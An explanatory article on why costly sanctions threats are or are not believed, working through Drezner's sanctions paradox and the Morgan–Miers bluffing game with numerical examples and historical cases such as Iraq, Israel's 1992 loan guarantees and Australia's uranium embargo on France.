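# The sanctions paradox and the credibility of costly threats against major powers

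## What a costly sanctions threat is and when it is believed

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or aid by which one state, or a group of states, tries to change what another state does. Governments often threaten sanctions before imposing them, and a threat that works costs almost nothing. Carrying one out can be expensive for both sides, because exporters lose customers, manufacturers lose suppliers, and the state under sanctions may retaliate. A threatened government therefore has to judge whether the other side would carry out the threat. The doubt is greatest when the threatened state is a major economy on which the threatening states depend.

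In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that states are more willing to threaten sanctions against adversaries than against allies, but win larger concessions from allies. He began with two episodes from the early 1990s that the theories of the time could not explain together.

### Iraq and Israel

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council voted for a multilateral embargo on Iraq. Iraq's major trading partners all cooperated, and a military threat backed the embargo. Iraq lost about half of its pre-war national product, by Drezner's account far more than sanctions had cost any other country that century. The economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, both sanctions specialists, told Congress that December that sanctions would get Iraq out of Kuwait, though it might take more than a year. Iraq gave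 up no territory, and in early 1991 a US-led coalition retook Kuwait by force. Iraq's enormous losses had not moved Saddam Hussein in the embargo's first five months or so, and nobody can know whether a longer embargo would have.

The Security Council kept the embargo after the war and also demanded that Iraq disclose its weapons programmes, recognise the border with Kuwait and pay reparations. In 1999 Drezner counted these years as a failure too. Drezner (2022), in *How not to sanction*, judged them more favourably, citing evidence that the embargo had helped to bring about weapons inspections and concessions on the border, and had kept weapons materials out of the country. Saddam had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear programmes during the 1990s, but would not let anyone see that he had. Patrick Clawson, in a study of the Iraqi sanctions, found their success hard to judge because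 it was unclear what the senders meant them to accomplish. The outcome of the earlier demand is clearer, since Iraq refused to leave Kuwait.

The Israeli episode involved far less money and no threat of force. In September 1991 Israel asked the United States to guarantee $10 billion of loans over five years, which meant promising to repay the lenders if Israel did not. The money would help Israel absorb immigrants, most of them from the Soviet Union. According to *Bush to Decide on Israel's $10 Billion Loan* in The Christian Science Monitor, the guarantees would let Israel get commercial loans with lower interest and longer terms, in addition to its $3 billion in annual U.S. aid. President George H. W. Bush delayed the guarantees and then refused them unless Israel stopped building new settlements in the West Bank and Gaza.

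Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused to stop settlement construction. In March 1992 his defence minister, Moshe Arens, said that Israel would find the money elsewhere, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Israel Drops Bid for US Loan Guarantees*. Shamir's Likud party then lost the June election to Labor under Yitzhak Rabin, who promised to freeze construction, according to UPI's *Bush strikes Israel loan deal with Rabin* (1992). On 11 August Bush announced that the two governments had agreed on the guarantees. He told reporters that "we would not be going forward" without the change in settlement policy, according to the transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin of Israel* (1992).

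The freeze covered only new settlements, and building already under way continued. Bush's proposal did set an explicit penalty. It would deduct from the $10 billion in loan guarantees whatever Israel spent on construction in the territories after 1 October, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Tuesday, August 11, 1992*. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Settlers, Palestinians Rue Deal On Loan Guarantees to Israel* reported that Washington expected to make only small deductions for building already under way. Saeb Erekat, a Palestinian negotiator, thought Rabin had given nothing in return.

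It is unclear how much American pressure contributed to this outcome. The government that Bush pressed refused him, and the concession came from its successor. Drezner credits the pressure anyway, because American and Israeli officials agreed that Shamir's refusal had lost him the election. That is a reasonable reading but not the only one, since Rabin also told reporters that he wanted to move public money from settlements to problems such as unemployment. The demands in the two cases also differed, since Saddam would have had to hand back a conquered country, while Israel had only to stop starting new housing projects. A friendly relationship may explain why Israel gave way, but so may the smaller demand, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate these explanations.

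### The terms

Drezner defines economic coercion as a threat or act by a state or coalition (the *sender*) to disrupt economic exchange with a *target* unless the target meets a stated political demand. The definition covers refusals of aid and loan guarantees as well as embargoes, so he can discuss Israel alongside Iraq. From 1983 to 1986, for example, Australia (the sender) stopped shipping uranium to France (the target) because France would not halt its nuclear tests in the South Pacific.

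The *sender cost*, c_S, is what the sender loses if it carries out the sanctions in full, including losses from the target's response. Australia's uranium embargo against France had a clear sender cost. According to the economics site Econlib, the price of uranium oxide fell by nearly half in 1984, and France replaced the Australian supply for less than its old contract price, while Australia could not find other buyers. The *target cost*, c_T, was close to zero or even negative. Australia's embargo is an extreme case, but sender costs are routine. Drezner cites an estimate that American sanctions in the mid-1990s cost the United States close to $20 billion a year in lost exports, and Richard Farmer studied the domestic burden for the Congressional Budget Office at the request of congressional leaders.

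Sender costs can also be political. Bush angered the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, one of the strongest foreign-policy lobbies in Washington, by holding back the guarantees. The Iraqi government manipulated surveys to exaggerate child mortality and got much of the world to blame the United States and Britain for the suffering. Drezner argues that this made the Security Council less willing to impose sanctions on other countries.

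The sender and the target weigh these costs against their *stakes*, v_S and v_T, which are what winning the dispute is worth to each. Here v_S was the value to Australia of stopping the tests, and v_T was the value to France of continuing them.

A dispute over sanctions has two stages. In the *threat stage*, the target can still avoid the damage by conceding. If Australia had announced in January that shipments would stop in June, France would have had five months to concede. The *imposition stage* begins when the measures take effect, as they did for Iraq within days of its invasion of Kuwait.

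*Deterrence* uses a threat to prevent an act. Australia would have practised it by warning France, before any test took place, that a test would end the shipments. *Compellence* tries to get an act stopped or undone, as when the Security Council demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Sanctions can also serve denial, which means keeping a good from the target whatever the target does. In the lecture slides *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions*, Drezner (2026) separates denial from both deterrence and coercion because it comes with no demand, so the target has nothing to concede and the sender's credibility matters much less. He also says the deterrent effect of sanctions is very difficult to prove, and unclear for great powers.

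### The credibility problem

Suppose that a sender makes a demand and threatens sanctions, and the target refuses. The sender can either impose the sanctions and pay c_S, or back down and keep its trade. It can no longer win the dispute for free, so its choice depends only on whether paying c_S is better than not paying it. A target that can foresee this choice will ignore a threat that the sender would regret carrying out.

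A little arithmetic makes the condition exact. Let p be the chance that the sanctions, once in force, bring the target round, and let b be whatever the sender loses by backing down. Imposing the sanctions is worth p × v_S − c_S on average, and backing down is worth −b. The sender therefore goes ahead only if

p × v_S + b > c_S.

In a dispute worth 100 to the sender, sanctions might cost it 30 and have a one-in-ten chance of success. If backing down costs nothing, the sender gives up because the expected gain of 10 is less than the cost of 30, so the target has no reason to concede. If backing down would cost the sender 25, imposing sanctions also avoids that loss, which raises the expected benefit to 35. The same threat is then *credible*, meaning that the target expects the sender to carry it out after a refusal, because the sender would prefer that to backing down.

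To work, a threat must be believed, and the sanctions must also hurt the target more than the concession would. If v_T is greater than c_T, the target will refuse to concede even when it is certain of the sanctions. Iraq was already under the embargo and still stayed in Kuwait.

In practice the target cannot observe v_S or b directly, and a sender that cares little has reason to talk as if it cared a great deal. Drezner describes how governments make empty threats because a threat might succeed at no cost, and how targets learn to discount threats as a result. A determined sender can try to set itself apart by doing something a bluffer would find too costly. The political scientist David Baldwin used this argument to defend choosing costly measures on purpose, and Lisa Martin, who studied sanctions coalitions, added that a great power's visible sacrifices can persuade other states to join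 in.

This is consistent with the arithmetic, in which a high c_S weakens the threat, because the costs fall at different times. Costs that a sender has already taken on are evidence of how much it cares, while costs that it would bear only after a refusal are a reason to doubt that it will act. Bush's quarrel with the lobby was a cost of the first kind, since he took it on while the guarantees were still in dispute and Congress was reluctant to back him. A president who announces that he will one day cut off a vital supplier has not yet borne any cost. Drezner was sceptical even of the signalling argument, because many of the successful episodes on record were not particularly costly to the sender.

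### What can rescue a costly threat

High stakes are one of four things that can make a sender willing to bear the cost of sanctions. The coalition against Iraq went on to fight a war for Kuwait, and governments prepared to do that were unlikely to give up an embargo because of lost trade with Iraq. But high stakes persuade a target only if it can see them, and senders exaggerate how much they have at stake.

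Concern for later disputes changes b. A sender that expects to quarrel with the same target again may impose sanctions at a loss now so that its next threat is more likely to be believed. But the target can also look ahead and resist today's demand for fear that conceding would invite another. This is the core of Drezner's explanation for why adversaries threaten sanctions so often and gain so little.

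A sender can also raise b deliberately by making a commitment that would be damaging to break. A leader may promise sanctions in public, or a legislature may write them into law so that stopping them requires an open and embarrassing waiver. Scholars disagree about whether domestic support or opposition helps more, and Drezner sets out both views. In one, united support makes a reversal less likely. In the other, a leader who threatens sanctions despite domestic opposition may look more determined, because making the threat itself brings political harm.

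The remaining remedy is to lower c_S by choosing narrower measures or spreading the burden over several states. However, narrower measures also tend to cost the target less, and each additional coalition member has a reason to let illicit trade continue and profit from it while the others bear the loss.

### Central AI producers

A *central AI producer* is a state that supplies a large share of the world's AI models, chips, computing capacity or the inputs to them. Sanctions on such a state would hurt the senders because their own companies and public services run on what it sells, and few other suppliers could take its place. A hospital or bank that has built its work around one country's models or chips cannot switch suppliers as easily as France, which could buy uranium elsewhere at a better price. Senders that also sell to the producer would lose a large market, and the producer could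 retaliate by cutting off supplies. Drezner lists these dangers for great powers in general, which he calls the states most able and willing to resist. He says they impose *countersanctions*, which are economic measures against the sender in reply, and that the effects can spread through the world economy. He considers denial rarely possible, with a partial exception for goods that have a monopoly supplier. Such a monopoly helps a state impose sanctions and also protects it from them.

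The United States and China already have this problem with each other. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under American licences, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China had ordered few of them as it tried to build its own chips. In the same interview he said that the United States did not want to decouple its economy from China's. Saying so in public gives China some reason to doubt that the United States would carry out a threat of very broad sanctions.

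No binding international AI agreement that provides for economic sanctions was in force at the start of December 2026. The nearest candidate was the framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, which leaves disputes to negotiation and other peaceful means. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only the European Union's ratification, and the convention needs five to enter into force.

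## Drezner's model of why adversaries threaten often and gain little

Drezner uses one cause, *conflict expectations*, to explain both why adversaries threaten sanctions often and why they gain little from them. The term refers to how many further disputes two states expect to have with each other, and so how much each fears that giving way now will weaken it later. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, presented this as a mathematical model a year before the book. In the model, a sender that expects few disputes threatens sanctions only if it would lose very little and the target would lose a great deal. A sender that expects many disputes will threaten sanctions even when they would be costly to itself, but a target that expects many will concede less.

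### Assumptions and moves

Drezner (1999) makes two assumptions in *A model of economic coercion*, the theory chapter of his book. The first is that each government acts as a single rational decision-maker, so parliaments, lobbies and elections play no part. The second is that states that expect frequent conflict with each other care more about how the current dispute divides advantages between them and about their reputation for toughness.

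Political scientists say a state is concerned about *relative gains* when it judges an outcome partly by how its rival does. A government that gives up a naval base, for example, is weaker in the next dispute, and its opponent is stronger. Conceding can also damage the target's reputation, because others may expect it to concede again. These worries are small between allies, since neither expects to need an advantage over the other.

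In Drezner's game, the sender either leaves the matter alone or makes a demand and threatens sanctions. The target then concedes something or refuses. If it refuses, the sender can back down or impose the sanctions. Imposing them leads to what Drezner calls deadlock, in which trade is disrupted and nothing is settled. A sender that would rather back down than accept deadlock cannot make a credible threat, so it has no reason to threaten. A sender that prefers deadlock can demand the most that the target would concede to avoid the sanctions.

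Drezner derives four predictions, which depend on conflict expectations and on the gap between the target's cost and the sender's:

- Between allies with a large gap in costs, the sender wins significant concessions.
- Between adversaries with a large gap, it wins moderate concessions.
- Between allies with a small gap, it does not attempt coercion.
- Between adversaries with a small gap, it makes the attempt and wins minor concessions.

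### An illustration with numbers

A simplified version of the game, which illustrates the logic but does not use Drezner's own equations, reproduces this pattern. Each government counts its own gains and losses in full and also puts a weight k on the other side's, so that a loss of 10 for the other side is worth 10 × k to that government. The weight k is low between allies and high between adversaries.

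If the sender imposes sanctions, it loses c_S and values the target's loss at k × c_T. If it drops the matter, nothing changes. It therefore prefers imposing when

k × c_T > c_S.

The target compares conceding with enduring the sanctions. Conceding something worth x costs it x, and the sender's gain matters to it as a further loss of k × x, which makes (1 + k) × x in all. Enduring the sanctions costs it c_T, minus the k × c_S that it gains from seeing the sender lose as well. The largest concession it accepts is the one that makes these two totals equal:

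x = (c_T − k × c_S) / (1 + k).

In this example, the target's cost is always 10, k is 0.2 for allies and 0.8 for adversaries, and the sender's cost is either 1 or 6.

| Relationship | Sender's cost | Value to the sender of imposing (k × c_T − c_S) | Largest concession | Drezner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 1 | 1 | 8.2 | Significant |
| Adversaries | 1 | 7 | 5.1 | Moderate |
| Allies | 6 | −4 | None, as the threat is not credible | No attempt |
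| Adversaries | 6 | 2 | 2.9 | Minor |

The paradox arises because k affects both governments. When it rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the sender values the target's loss at 8 instead of 2, so a sender that would lose 6 is now willing to impose sanctions. But the target now counts each unit it concedes as a loss of 1.8 units instead of 1.2, because it minds the sender's gain more. The target also finds the sanctions easier to bear, since they hurt a rival too. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* makes the same point, that adversaries often prefer economic losses now to political losses later.

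When sanctions would cost the sender 6, an ally would concede 7.3 if it believed the threat. It concedes nothing because it knows the sender would not carry the threat out. Something like this happened after the United States passed the Helms–Burton Act in 1996, which penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba. The companies' home governments saw the law as a violation of their sovereignty, and sanctions on a few firms threatened to become a trade war between allies. The Clinton administration made a deal with the European Union not to implement the measures. Drezner thinks his model explains the retreat, because the allies' resistance had raised the cost of sanctions to the United States.

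The table also exaggerates how much more allies concede than adversaries, because senders threaten allies only when the costs are lopsided. The only threat against an ally wins 8.2, while the two threats against adversaries win 4.0 on average. When the costs are the same, the gap narrows to 8.2 against 5.1. Differences in publicity also distort the comparison. American officials pressed South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and said nothing in public until afterwards, whereas Boris Yeltsin announced economic pressure on Ukraine on national television. Drezner argues that scholars had studied mainly the public disputes between adversaries, and had therefore concluded that sanctions hardly ever work.

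The results are worse for a sender that would lose as much as the target, which can happen when two large economies depend on each other. Suppose sanctions would cost each side 10. The threat is then credible only if k exceeds 1, meaning the sender cares more about its rival's loss than about an equal loss of its own. But if the target's k also exceeds 1, it would rather suffer the sanctions than concede anything. If k is 0.8 for both, the target would concede 1.1 to avoid the sanctions, but the sender would not impose them. No level of shared hostility makes a threat against an equal both credible and productive. To succeed, the sender needs a reason to act other than the target's losses, or a way to reduce its own cost, such as narrower sanctions.

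This conclusion depends on both governments having the same k. If the sender expected many disputes and the target expected few, the sender could make a costly threat credible and the target would make a large concession. With a sender cost of 6, a sender weight of 0.8 and a target weight of 0.2, the sender would win a concession of 7.3. This combination is probably rare, because a target that receives a costly threat learns something about how the sender sees the relationship.

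### What counts as an ally

Nobody can observe conflict expectations directly, so Drezner uses political alignment as a substitute, reasoning that adversaries expect more clashes than allies do. He considers this satisfactory for formal allies and long-standing rivals, but admits that other pairs are harder to classify and that a researcher might classify them to suit the result once it is known.

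Knowing how a dispute ended can bias judgments about how much conflict the two governments expected, even in one of Drezner's opening examples. The United States and Israel were close partners in 1992, but they had no mutual defence treaty and had long disagreed about settlements. Someone who knows that Israel agreed to a freeze will naturally stress the partnership. If Rabin had refused, the same person could have cited the disagreement over settlements as evidence that both governments expected more disputes.

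A formal alliance does not settle the question either. Denmark and the United States have belonged to NATO since 1949, yet in January 2026 Drezner named Denmark as a sanctions case from the previous ten weeks. The two governments may have stopped behaving like allies, and their conflict expectations may have risen, but this would defend the model only if there were evidence of the change from before the dispute.

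Drezner treats conflict expectations as fixed before the game starts, though he acknowledges that a sanctions dispute might alter them. An ally that has just received a threat has good reason to expect another. If each threat makes the ally a little more like an adversary, senders may be able to win large concessions from it only a few times.

### Whether allies face smaller demands

Israel faced a much smaller demand than Iraq did, and allies in general may face smaller demands than adversaries. Baldwin compared judging statecraft to judging a diving contest, where scores reflect the difficulty of the dive. Drezner accepts the point. He compares what the target gave up with what would have happened without any pressure, and he counts a compromise as a partial success if it was worth more to the sender than the sanctions cost.

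In the model, a rational sender demands less of an adversary than of an ally because it knows the adversary will concede less. Drezner advises governments to do the same, and says the United States should not expect from China what it could obtain from Japan. If senders followed this advice, adversaries might meet their demands as often as allies do, but with smaller concessions.

A better test compares cases in which the demand is the same. Drezner looked for such cases in Russia's relations with the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union and in American efforts to stop nuclear proliferation in Korea. Russia made the same formal demands of all fourteen states. It coerced adversaries more often than allies, and accepted higher costs to do so, but the allies conceded far more. Drezner found significant concessions in all the cases where the target had low conflict expectations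 and faced no military threat, and only in those cases.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of Iraq with Israel, though the same demand can matter more to one target than to another. A government that already wanted close ties with Moscow lost little by agreeing to them, while one that had built its policy on independence from Russia lost much more. Alignment therefore measures both how many disputes a target expects and how much it dislikes what the sender wants. An ally may give way simply because v_T, the value to it of winning the dispute, is low.

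The Korean comparison has a similar weakness. The United States wanted South Korea in the mid-1970s and North Korea in the early 1990s to give up their nuclear weapons programmes, and Drezner judged that refusing would have harmed the two countries roughly equally. South Korea complied under pressure, while North Korea would not meet all of the American demands without a reward. He attributes the difference to North Korea expecting many more disputes with Washington. But South Korea also had an American alliance to protect it, which made its own bomb less necessary and could explain the concession even if South Korea had given no thought to future disputes.

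The Russian evidence also weakened over time. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied the model to Russia's pressure on the same states in the 2000s. Russia still used economic coercion extensively, but it achieved considerably less than in the 1990s, and the model predicted the outcomes less accurately. They tentatively suggest that Russia's early successes had persuaded many of its neighbours to find other trading partners and energy supplies, which reduced the target cost of Russia's next threat.

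### Whether relative gains are enough

A weight of 0.8 is a strong assumption. It means a government would give up almost $8 billion to make a rival lose $10 billion. That might make sense in a world of only two states, but when there are many, a sender that gives up $6 billion to inflict a $10 billion loss gains $4 billion relative to its rival and loses $6 billion relative to every other state.

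The behaviour of small targets is also hard to explain this way. A concession by a country the size of Estonia barely changes a balance of power that already favours Russia overwhelmingly. Drezner noticed this difficulty, but still found that conflict expectations affected how small states responded to great powers. He took the finding as a problem for neorealism, the theory that states care above all about the distribution of power. It may also be a sign that reputation matters more than relative gains, since a small state can do little about the balance of power but can avoid becoming known as easy to push around.

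The sender's motive affects which costly threats are credible. A sender motivated by relative gains benefits directly from the target's losses, so its threats are more credible when the sanctions are more destructive. A sender motivated by reputation benefits from carrying out a threat because others will then believe its next one, and this benefit does not depend on how much the target loses.

Relative gains explain threats between friends even less well. A government with a k of zero gains nothing from its ally's losses, so it would never accept harm to itself to impose them. But Bush withheld the loan guarantees despite some political damage to himself, probably because he wanted settlement construction to stop, not because he valued Israel's financial difficulties. The sender's stakes in the dispute are a simpler explanation for such threats.

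Australia's uranium embargo against France is even harder to explain with the model. The two countries were on friendly terms, and the embargo cost Australia more than it cost France. Drezner predicts no coercion attempt in those circumstances, but Australia withheld its uranium for three years. An older explanation, which he calls the domestic politics approach, fits the episode better. On this view, governments impose sanctions because voters want them to do something, and the effect on the target is secondary. Drezner does not deny that such pressures exist, but he argues that they can push a dispute in either direction, so their effects may largely cancel out over many cases. If so, the model is useful for describing a general pattern but less reliable for predicting what one government will do.

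### Exceptions to the model

Drezner adds two caveats to the basic game, along with a choice between sanctions and inducements. One caveat concerns changes in a government's preferences, which the basic game treats as fixed. If a new government wants different things from the old one, its concessions are weak evidence of how the old one weighed the threat. The change from Shamir to Rabin comes close to this case. If American pressure helped bring about that change, it worked through Israeli voters, who are not part of a model of two unified governments.

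The caveat about non-negotiable demands matters more, because it helps to explain why anyone imposes sanctions at all. In the simplified game, the sender knows the target's limit, asks for exactly that much and gets it, so sanctions never take effect. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, concluded that in real disputes, too, most successes should come in the threat stage, before sanctions begin. But some demands cannot be partly met. Suppose the sender insists on a concession worth 6 and would lose 1 by imposing sanctions. An ally, with a limit of 8.2, agrees. An adversary, with a limit of 5.1, refuses, and the sender imposes sanctions because it prefers deadlock to dropping the demand. As long as nothing changes, neither government has a reason to change its position, and the sanctions can continue for years. Drezner expects this kind of stalemate between adversaries.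 The Security Council's demand that Iraq withdraw from Kuwait left similarly little room for compromise.

An *inducement*, or reward for conceding, can sometimes break the deadlock. In the example, the adversary is 0.9 short of accepting, so a payment of that size would close the gap. The sender would gain, since it values the resulting deal at 9.2 and the deadlock at 7. But a payment also strengthens a rival, which may cause trouble again to earn another. Drezner therefore expects senders to reward adversaries only in a narrow set of circumstances. The Clinton administration considered economic and military coercion against North Korea before it reluctantly chose inducements. In Drezner's account, it chose them because it would not compromise on proliferation and the reward cost little.

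The line between a threat and an inducement is not always clear. Israel had asked for a new benefit, so one could describe the 1992 agreement as a reward for the settlement freeze. Under Drezner's definition it was coercion. But if it was a reward, one of the best-known successes of coercion against a friendly state is weaker evidence that threats work between friends.

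## How the sender's own costs weaken a threat when resolve is uncertain

In the simplified version of Drezner's game, the sender knows how much the target would concede. Real governments have to guess, because a target that would give way once sanctions began to hurt has an incentive to act like one that never would. The political scientists T. Clifton Morgan and A. C. Miers presented a game about this problem at a conference in 1999. They never published it, but other scholars cited it widely, and *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) sets it out in full. In this game, the target is more likely to resist when sanctions cost the sender more, even though the sender carries out its threat just as often.

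### Moves and payoffs

The game begins after the sender has made a demand and threatened sanctions. The target either yields or holds out. If it holds out, the sender either backs down or imposes sanctions. If the sender imposes them, the target either complies or stands firm. The demand is all or nothing, and if the sender backs down, it loses only the prize.

Sanctions cost both sides less if they end early. If the target complies after sanctions begin, the sender bears only a fraction β of its full cost and the target only a fraction α of its own.

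| Outcome | Sender receives | Target receives |
|---|---|---|
| Target yields to the threat | v_S | 0 |
| Target holds out, sender backs down | 0 | v_T |
| Sender imposes, target complies | v_S − β × c_S | −α × c_T |
| Sender imposes, target stands firm | −c_S | v_T − c_T |

Targets are either *firm* or *yielding*. A firm target values the dispute at more than the full cost of sanctions, so it holds out whatever the sender does. A yielding target would comply once sanctions began. Suppose the dispute is worth 4 to it, sanctions would cost it 10 in full, and α is 0.3. Complying early would leave it at −3 (−0.3 × 10) and holding out at −6 (4 − 10), so it would comply. The sender cannot tell which kind it faces and knows only the share of yielding targets, p. The target, however, knows the sender's costs and stakes exactly.

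### Why neither government can be predictable

If the sender always imposed sanctions after a refusal, every yielding target would give way to avoid them. Only firm targets would then hold out, and the sender would bear the cost c_S each time without gaining a concession. If the sender never imposed sanctions, every yielding target would hold out, and so many refusals would come from yielding targets that imposing sanctions would usually be worthwhile. The sender would therefore have reason to abandon either policy once the target anticipated it. Except in extreme cases, the only stable outcome is for yielding targets to bluff sometimes and for the sender to call the bluff sometimes. The probabilities of these choices can describe how unsure each government is about what the other will decide, so neither government has to choose at random.

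Let h be the chance that a yielding target holds out. Of all targets, a share p × h are then bluffing and a share 1 − p are firm. Imposing sanctions gains the sender v_S − β × c_S against a bluffer and loses it c_S against a firm target. The sender is willing to go either way only if these gains and losses balance:

p × h × (v_S − β × c_S) = (1 − p) × c_S,

which gives

h = c_S × (1 − p) / [p × (v_S − β × c_S)].

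The sender's own chance of imposing sanctions, q, must leave a yielding target equally undecided. Yielding is worth 0 to that target. Holding out wins it v_T if the sender backs down and costs it α × c_T if the sender does not. The two options are equal when (1 − q) × v_T = q × α × c_T, so

q = v_T / (v_T + α × c_T).

For the yielding target described above, q is 4/7, or about 57 percent.

### What a higher sender cost does

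Suppose winning is worth 10 to the sender, a share p = 0.6 of targets are yielding, and β is 0.3. The threat succeeds when a yielding target does not bluff. If yielding targets bluff with probability h, this happens in a share p × (1 − h) of disputes.

| Sender's cost (c_S) | Yielding targets that hold out | Threats that succeed | Imposed sanctions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 51% | 18% |
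| 5 | 39% | 36% | 37% |
| 8 | 70% | 18% | 51% |

Once the target has refused, imposing sanctions and backing down are both worth zero to the sender on average. Its expected gain therefore comes entirely from targets that yield to the threat. That gain falls from 5.1 to 3.6 to 1.8 as the sender's cost rises.

When c_S reaches about 10.3, every yielding target holds out. Above that level the threat is worthless because the sender never imposes sanctions. Even with 60 percent of refusals coming from bluffers, it would lose on average by doing so. The general formula for this limit is p × v_S / (1 − p + p × β). If sanctions that worked cost the sender as much as sanctions that failed (β = 1), the limit would fall to p × v_S, or 6 in this example, which is the simple credibility condition for a sender that loses nothing by backing down.

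The formula for q does not contain c_S, so below the limit, a sender that would lose 8 carries out its threats exactly as often as one that would lose 2. Each government has to act in a way that keeps the other undecided, so each one's costs affect how the other behaves. When sanctions become more expensive for the sender, it will impose them only if the target is more likely to be bluffing, so yielding targets bluff more often.

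The target's cost, c_T, has an equally odd effect. A higher c_T lowers q, so the sender follows through less often when sanctions would hurt the target more. This is because a smaller risk of sanctions is enough to make a yielding target hesitate to refuse when the sanctions are more painful. Morgan and Kobayashi instead attribute the effect to the sender treating defiance of very painful sanctions as strong evidence of a firm target, but in the equilibrium the sender's belief after a refusal does not depend on c_T.

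Painful sanctions also help the sender by turning some firm targets into yielding ones. If sanctions would cost the sender 5, raising p, the probability that the target is yielding, from 0.6 to 0.7 lifts the success rate of threats from 36 to 52 percent. Major powers can often find other suppliers or customers, so fewer of them are likely to be yielding. If p is only 0.3, a threat that would cost the sender 2 succeeds 15 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when p is 0.6, and a threat that would cost more than 3.8 is worthless.

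### Selection effects

The game also explains why governments impose sanctions that usually fail. In 100 disputes where sanctions would cost the sender 2, about 51 targets yield to the threat. The other 49 hold out, and the sender imposes sanctions on about 28 of them, of which 5 comply. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions would count 5 successes in 28, although the sender won 56 of the 100 disputes. This *selection effect* arises because the more easily moved targets have mostly yielded before sanctions are imposed.

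Because of selection, higher costs to the sender can raise the success rate of imposed sanctions even as the sender wins fewer disputes. When sanctions would cost the sender 8, only 18 targets yield to the threat. The sender imposes sanctions on about 47 of the remaining 82, and 24 comply. Imposed sanctions now work about half the time, but the sender wins only 42 disputes instead of 56. The success rate rises only because the targets that refuse the threat now include more that would comply once sanctioned. Someone looking at imposed sanctions alone might wrongly conclude that governments should choose measures that hurt themselves.

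Morgan and Kobayashi write that imposed sanctions in this game cannot work more than half the time, even in the best conditions. Their own formulas give a different ceiling. The chance that a target under sanctions complies is

c_S / [v_S + (1 − β) × c_S],

which passes one half once c_S exceeds v_S / (1 + β), or about 7.7 here. Just below the limit of 10.3 it is 60 percent. It can never exceed p, because a refusal cannot make a target look more yielding than it did before. The claim therefore holds wherever at most half of all targets are yielding, and wherever sanctions are cheap enough for the sender, but not in general.

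Other models lead to similar conclusions. Smith (1995), in *The success and use of economic sanctions*, used a continuous-time game in which one side is uncertain about the other to show that the sender's decision to impose sanctions is tied to the target's decision to resist. Lacy and Niou, in *Economic Sanctions*, concluded that sanctions likely to succeed will do so as threats, and that senders must sometimes impose sanctions that are unlikely to succeed. In the Morgan and Miers game, this is because targets that yield to threats would stop yielding if senders never imposed sanctions after a refusal.

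Selection by the sender can instead make imposed sanctions more likely to succeed. Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, note that after a refusal, a calculating sender imposes sanctions only where it still sees a good chance of success. Morgan and Miers rule this out within a group of similar disputes, because their sender learns only that the target refused. A sender with good intelligence could identify which targets were bluffing, and its imposed sanctions would then succeed more often. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, found that the unmeasured factors that lead to sanctions tend to go with failure, which suggests that selection by targets has the stronger effect.

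### When the target doubts the sender

The result that c_S does not change the sender's behaviour depends on whose resolve is uncertain. Hovi and colleagues reverse the uncertainty in their game. The target knows its own breaking point but not whether the sender will do nothing, impose lenient sanctions that the target can endure, or impose potent ones that would make it comply.

Without the lenient option, a sender imposes potent sanctions only if v_S + b > β × c_S, where b is the domestic cost of doing nothing. A higher c_S now weakens the threat, as common sense suggests, because fewer senders meet this condition and a target that knows this thinks sanctions are less likely. The target defies the threat if it puts the chance of potent sanctions below v_T / (v_T + α × c_T). This is the same expression as q, and it is again 57 percent for the yielding target above. In the Morgan and Miers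 game, the sender's chance of imposing potent sanctions settles at that figure. Here the figure is a threshold, so a modest rise in the sender's cost can push the target's estimate below it and make the threat fail completely.

Lenient sanctions would never make the target comply, but they would still cost it something, so the possibility of them lowers the chance of potent sanctions needed to deter it. If the target sees a 30 percent chance of lenient sanctions that would cost it 2, that threshold falls from 57 to 49 percent.

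Hovi and colleagues show that imposed sanctions cannot work under complete information, because a target that would comply under sanctions and knows they are coming has no reason to wait for them. Sanctions can therefore succeed after they are imposed only if the target misjudged something and then corrected its mistake. Their example of a target that doubted the sender's determination is the Soviet Union in 1933. Britain had threatened action against Soviet imports unless Moscow called off the trial of six arrested British citizens. The court convicted five of them in April and sent two to prison. Britain imposed a far-reaching embargo a week later, and the Soviet government retaliated, but talks began by June. The prisoners were soon free, and both sides withdrew their measures.

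Hovi and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove the Soviets had thought the threat empty. Britain was also asking for less by then. It had first demanded that there be no trial, but after the verdicts it wanted only two prisoners back, so Moscow may have responded to the easier demand as well as to Britain's show of resolve.

Hovi and colleagues advise senders against hiding their determination. Surprise makes imposed sanctions more likely to succeed, but it also makes the original violation more likely. Both sides are then hurt by sanctions that a clear warning could have prevented.

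### Promising to stop

Both games assume that the sender lifts sanctions as soon as the target complies. Eaton and Engers (1990), in *Sanctions*, showed that this assumption matters a great deal. In their main model, two governments that know everything about each other take turns indefinitely. The target chooses how far to comply, and the sender chooses whether to impose sanctions that hurt both. If the harm does not depend on the target's next move, the target may never comply and the sender may never impose sanctions. The sender can win concessions only by imposing sanctions at least occasionally.

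Under *contingent sanctions*, however, the sender imposes sanctions if compliance falls below a set level, and the threat alone can win lasting concessions. The threat is credible because the sender can gain more from better compliance in every later round than it loses from one round of sanctions.

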